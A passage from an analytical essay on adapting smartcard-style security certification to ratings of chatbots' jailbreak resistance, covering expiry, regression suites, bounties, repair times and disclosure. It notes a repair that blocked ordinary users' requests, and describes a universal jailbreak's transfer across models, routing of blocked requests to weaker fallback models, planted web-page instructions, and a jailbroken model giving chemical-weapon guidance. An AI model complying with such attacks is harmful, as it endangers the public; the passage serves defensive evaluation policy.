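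A certificate holder can ask for a review if the certificate expires within nine months, if the product or something that affects its security has changed, or if the holder wants to test the product against current attacks. A certification body can also start a review. National authorities must check at least 4% of certificates a year, choosing them by risk. If they chose at random, a certificate would have about an 18% chance of being checked within five years. Many certificates may therefore expire without the product having a second vulnerability analysis.

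The holder must also analyse any possible flaw that comes to light and, where applicable, calculate its attack potential. If an attacker at the certified level could exploit the flaw and the holder can't fix it, the certification body withdraws the certificate. If a fix is possible, the holder proposes one and the certification body reviews the certificate. The certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days while it waits for a remedy, and a national authority can extend the suspension to a year in total.

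The scoring rules change too, but slowly. ENISA issued a second version of its smartcard document in February 2025, mainly to clarify the rules on access to closely held information. The European Commission made it binding ten months later, in December, for evaluations that started after the change. That delay matters little for a card that stays in use for years.

The development board's *Certificate validity* (CCDB, 2021) agrees with Thiebeauld that a certificate is technically valid only when issued, because nobody can predict how attacks will develop. The five-year limit is administrative. It sets how long certifiers list a product and keep its evidence, and isn't a claim about how long the product stays secure. Buyers have to decide for themselves whether a product is still secure enough.

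### What changes in an AI product

A chatbot's developer can change many of its parts separately, often without renaming the product. The table gives an unofficial estimate of which certification factors each change would affect most.

| Part | What a change can do | Factors affected |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | make an old jailbreak work again, or stop one that worked | elapsed time, expertise |
| Classifiers | force attackers to find new wording, or lead to more bans | elapsed time, access |
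| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | reveal or hide how the safeguards work | knowledge, elapsed time |
| Context length (how much text the model can read at once) | let an attacker fit a long attack into fewer requests | access |
| Tools | let an outsider plant instructions in a web page without an account, or run code on the developer's machines | access, equipment |
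| Memory (notes kept between conversations) | let an instruction planted once affect later conversations | access, elapsed time for exploitation |
| Routing to other models | send a request to a model with weaker safeguards | elapsed time, expertise |

Adding tools or memory could change a rating even if the model refused exactly the same requests as before. Suppose a chatbot gains a web browser. An attacker who previously had to take over a user's account can now put hidden instructions on a page the user is likely to open. The access score falls, even though the developer hasn't changed the weights.

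Routing makes it harder to define the product being rated. When its classifiers block a request, Claude Fable 5 passes it to the older Opus 4.8, so a rating for Fable 5 alone would not cover everything its users can reach. If the developer later replaced the fallback model, the evaluator would have to test the new combination.

Changing a model's settings can affect its rating as much as replacing the model. In September 2025, a researcher built a universal jailbreak by combining published techniques, and later tried it on 23 models with 179 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if an automated judge gave the answer its top score. On Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the jailbreak worked for 99.4% of the requests with reasoning switched off and 23.5% with reasoning set to high. With a difference that large, a rating of Kimi K2.5 would mean little unless it included the reasoning setting.

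Few of these changes would count as minor under EUCC's definition. A software developer can often show that a new menu doesn't change the encryption code, but nobody can yet show from a model's weights that training it to write better code has left its refusals intact. Since almost any retraining "may" weaken the safeguards, an honest impact analysis would usually lead to re-evaluation. Maintenance would suit changes outside the model, such as a new layout for the chat window.

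The rule that fixing an exploitable flaw counts as a major change causes more problems. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case updates its safeguards every 24 hours. If each update fixed such a flaw, the developer would need a re-evaluation every day.

EUCC partly addresses this problem by allowing a manufacturer to have its procedure for issuing patches certified along with the product. The manufacturer can then release a patch for a critical flaw at once, as long as it submits the patch to the laboratory within five working days. An AI scheme could certify a developer's procedure for updating classifiers in the same way. The laboratory would still have to keep up with the updates, though it could run a standard set of tests on each one and study a few closely.

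### Five years and eight weeks

ENISA estimates that a card generation stays in use for about three to five years. It allows three person-months for testing a new chip, which for one evaluator is 5% of the life of a five-year certificate.

AI products change much faster. On 3 August 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) described GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before the end of September. If a rating had to last only eight weeks, 5% of its life would be less than three days. Finishing three person-months of work in that time would take more than 20 evaluators, and few organisations have that many people who can break a well-defended model.

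The comparison overstates the problem in one way, since an old model's rating may matter for much longer than eight weeks. Developers often keep the old model available after releasing a new one, as Anthropic has with Opus 4.8. Evaluators can also start before the release, but then the developer may change the product during the evaluation, as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI had broken them.

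The updates that shorten a rating's life also let a developer fix flaws quickly. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user overnight, whereas a card maker that has shipped a million cards with a flaw in the chip may have to wait for the next generation to remove it.

### Attacks that last and protections that change

The September 2025 jailbreak carried over well between different companies' models. Its inventor needed two to three hours to make it reliable on one model, and about three days later they had confirmed that it worked unchanged on three of four frontier models. In the smartcard table's terms, identification on the first model covered most of the work for the others.

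It also kept working after its inventor began reporting it, in September 2025, to the developers that had a way to receive reports. In 2026 tests with the models' reasoning turned off, it still got the top score on 26 of 29 cyberattack requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro and on almost all the requests to DeepSeek's models. Anyone who had saved the text could have kept using it through several rounds of releases.

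Other developers' newer models resisted the jailbreak much better than their older ones. The jailbreak worked every time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but never on Claude Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 5. It worked almost every time on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and never on Muse Spark 1.1, whose safeguards blocked all 179 requests when reasoning was on. On Kimi K3, it worked about 20% of the time with reasoning off and never with it on.

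These improvements are large, but they are against one attack that some of the developers may have known about. A developer can block a known attack and leave similar ones open. xAI's Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak with this text in autumn 2025, and Grok models resisted it far better in later tests. Yet most of the attacks that FAR.AI's expert put together still worked on Grok 4.5.

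Safeguards can also get weaker. Franco's success rate for persuasion was 18 times higher on Claude Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. Whether the cause was weaker safeguards or his newer attacker model, the Fable 5 rate would have been far too low for Fable 5.1.

Davies stresses that safeguards improve mainly through developers' investment. A more capable successor therefore doesn't get better safeguards automatically. The developer has to keep investing in them, and may invest less when it is in a hurry.

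An old rating is a poor guide to a new model, which may be more or less resistant to attack. Old attacks are more useful because they take little effort to retry and some still work.

### Running old attacks again

A regression suite is a collection of past tests that software developers repeat after every change to make sure old bugs haven't come back. For a chatbot, the suite would contain every jailbreak that has worked on the company's models and, ideally, those that have worked on its rivals' models too.

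If an old public jailbreak from the suite works on a new model, breaking that model takes no more effort than finding and pasting the text. The first of the two systems that UK AISI timed would have failed such a test in minutes.

Passing the suite is much weaker evidence, since the developer may have trained the model on exactly those texts, so the suite should also contain variations. The inventor of the September 2025 jailbreak removed its six components one at a time and found that their importance differed between models. Removing the first component lowered the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, but the jailbreak still succeeded 47% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A suite with only the original text could miss a shorter version that works, or one that replaces the part a new classifier recognises.

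Even a varied attack suite contains only attacks people have already thought of. An evaluator could run it first, have an expert test only the models that withstand it, and fail the others without further testing.

### Testing only what changed

Evaluators could also reuse earlier results and test only the new parts. Smartcard laboratories already do this when a manufacturer puts new software on a certified chip. ENISA expects testing of the combined product to take one to three person-months, compared with about three for a new chip. Reusing results therefore saves two-thirds of the work at best and may save nothing for a complicated product.

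The method depends on clear boundaries between parts. An evaluator can test a new classifier alone and measure how many known attacks it blocks, but attackers need to get past both the classifier and the model. A request disguised heavily enough to fool the classifier may also confuse the model. A new model that reads disguised text better would therefore make the same classifier less useful, and testing either part alone would not reveal this.

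Partial testing is safest when a change, such as a lower limit on requests per account, can only restrict the attacker. A release with new weights, tools or memory needs tests of the whole product.

### Ratings with an expiry date

If a rating can't last, an evaluator can at least publish how long to trust it and for which configuration. The configuration should include the model version, the classifiers' version or date, the system prompt, the reasoning setting, the tools, the memory, the fallback models and the account type. EUCC already requires certification reports to include the settings the laboratory used.

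The harder part is choosing the date. Suppose that after a rating, easier attacks turn up at random, once every $m$ months on average. The chance that the rating is still correct after $t$ months is $e^{-t/m}$. To keep this chance at 90% or more, the rating must expire by

$$t = m \ln\frac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.105\,m.$$

If an easier attack appears every six months on average, the rating should expire after about 19 days. A five-year certificate would meet the same standard only if such attacks appeared no more than once every 47 years on average. The development board is therefore right to treat five years as an administrative period.

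Nobody has measured $m$ for a frontier model, and it would differ between models. An evaluator who guessed $m$ wrong could give buyers false confidence until the printed date. A rating should therefore lapse on that date, or earlier if any listed part of the configuration changes or someone reports an easier attack that the evaluator can reproduce. The two earlier triggers matter most for a chatbot, because its developer may change it many times before the printed date.

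If ratings expire every few weeks, small developers may be unable to pay for the new evaluations. A cheap fixed test could extend a rating for a short time between full evaluations, which would happen once or twice a year. Buyers would then need to know whether the current rating is based on the fixed test or a full evaluation.

### Bounties that never close

A bounty programme pays outsiders who report a working attack. If it stays open all year, it covers each new version from the first day without anyone commissioning a new evaluation. It also brings in people who know methods that the developer's own testers don't.

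Barton-Cooper and Gleave want such programmes to cover many kinds of harm, because companies have tended to run them for a month or two and limit them to very specific attacks. A jailbreak found a week after a programme closes may go unreported or appear on social media instead.

A bounty that brings in no reports doesn't show that a model is secure, because few people may have tried or the prize may have been lower than the black-market price. A programme can support a rating only if the developer publishes the prize, the number of people who took part, the hours they worked and how many succeeded. Without those figures, three months without a report could mean 5,000 hours of failed attacks or no attempts at all.

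### Rating the speed of repair

If safeguards will keep breaking, an evaluator can measure how quickly the developer fixes them. Suppose a new public jailbreak appears on average $D$ days after the last one was fixed, and the developer takes $R$ days to fix each. The share of time in which the public has a working jailbreak is

$$\frac{R}{D+R}.$$

| Days to fix ($R$) | New jailbreak after 9 days ($D$) | New jailbreak after 90 days ($D$) |
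|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 7 | 44% | 7% |
| 30 | 77% | 25% |

Suppose a developer's model is jailbroken nine days after each fix, and the next fix takes one day. A working jailbreak is then publicly available 10% of the time. If another developer's safeguards last 90 days but take 30 days to fix, that figure rises to 25%. A rating based only on the effort needed to break the safeguards would still rank the second developer higher. Anthropic's expectation that public jailbreaks would be available one day in five to ten depends on repairs as fast as the first developer's.

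Repair time is a suitable measure for a hosted model and an attacker who needs its help for weeks, but not for an attack that does its damage in an hour or for a model with public weights, which the developer can't repair. It also counts only jailbreaks the developer knows about, so a criminal could use a private one for months while the published repair time stayed short.

Developers could also shorten their repair times by blocking only the exact text in a report, or by blocking so much that ordinary users suffer, as Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 did to some extent. An evaluator should test each repair with variations of the attack and with harmless requests before counting it as complete.

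Measuring repair time also requires a start date. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that a model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he received only an automated reply. An evaluator can't measure the repair time of a company that doesn't acknowledge reports, so a sensible rule would count from the day the finder sent the report.

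### The dispute over disclosure

Ratings also depend on who may talk about a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report one. Both companies' bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's consent to disclose even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting flaws.

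The case for keeping a universal jailbreak secret is strong before a fix, because anyone who reads it can use it. There can still be reason for secrecy after one company repairs its model. The September 2025 jailbreak worked on many companies' models, some of them with public weights that nobody can patch, so publishing its text after the first repair would have helped attackers use it on the rest.

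Google objects to the whole approach. It prefers reports through its products' own feedback buttons because, it says, fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They tried the buttons and found that they could complain about an answer but not describe a jailbreak method. Google is probably right that no single fix will end jailbreaks, but a company can still block a known jailbreak while it works on the general problem.

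Their proposal stops short of full publication. Agreements could keep prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers at once. An independent clearinghouse would grade reports, warn every affected company, and publish how often each model breaks and how long repairs take. It would resemble CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC, though developers don't have to respond.

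Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this, since both find jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But Anthropic has already accepted much of what they ask for in cybersecurity. Its unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no non-disclosure agreement, lets finders report to other companies, and allows publication once the parties have agreed on a date.

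An evaluator who knows only the public attacks will overrate a model's resistance if a company holds an easier attack under a non-disclosure agreement. Smartcard certifiers avoid much of this problem because JHAS, the group that agrees on their scores, discusses new attacks in private. Chatbot evaluators could also learn about unpublished attacks, without publishing any prompts, if they had access to a clearinghouse's confidential reports.

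Software researchers have traditionally waited a few months before publishing vulnerabilities, and by then a developer may have replaced its flagship model. A report about the old model would help buyers only if the clearinghouse had also tried the attack on the new one.
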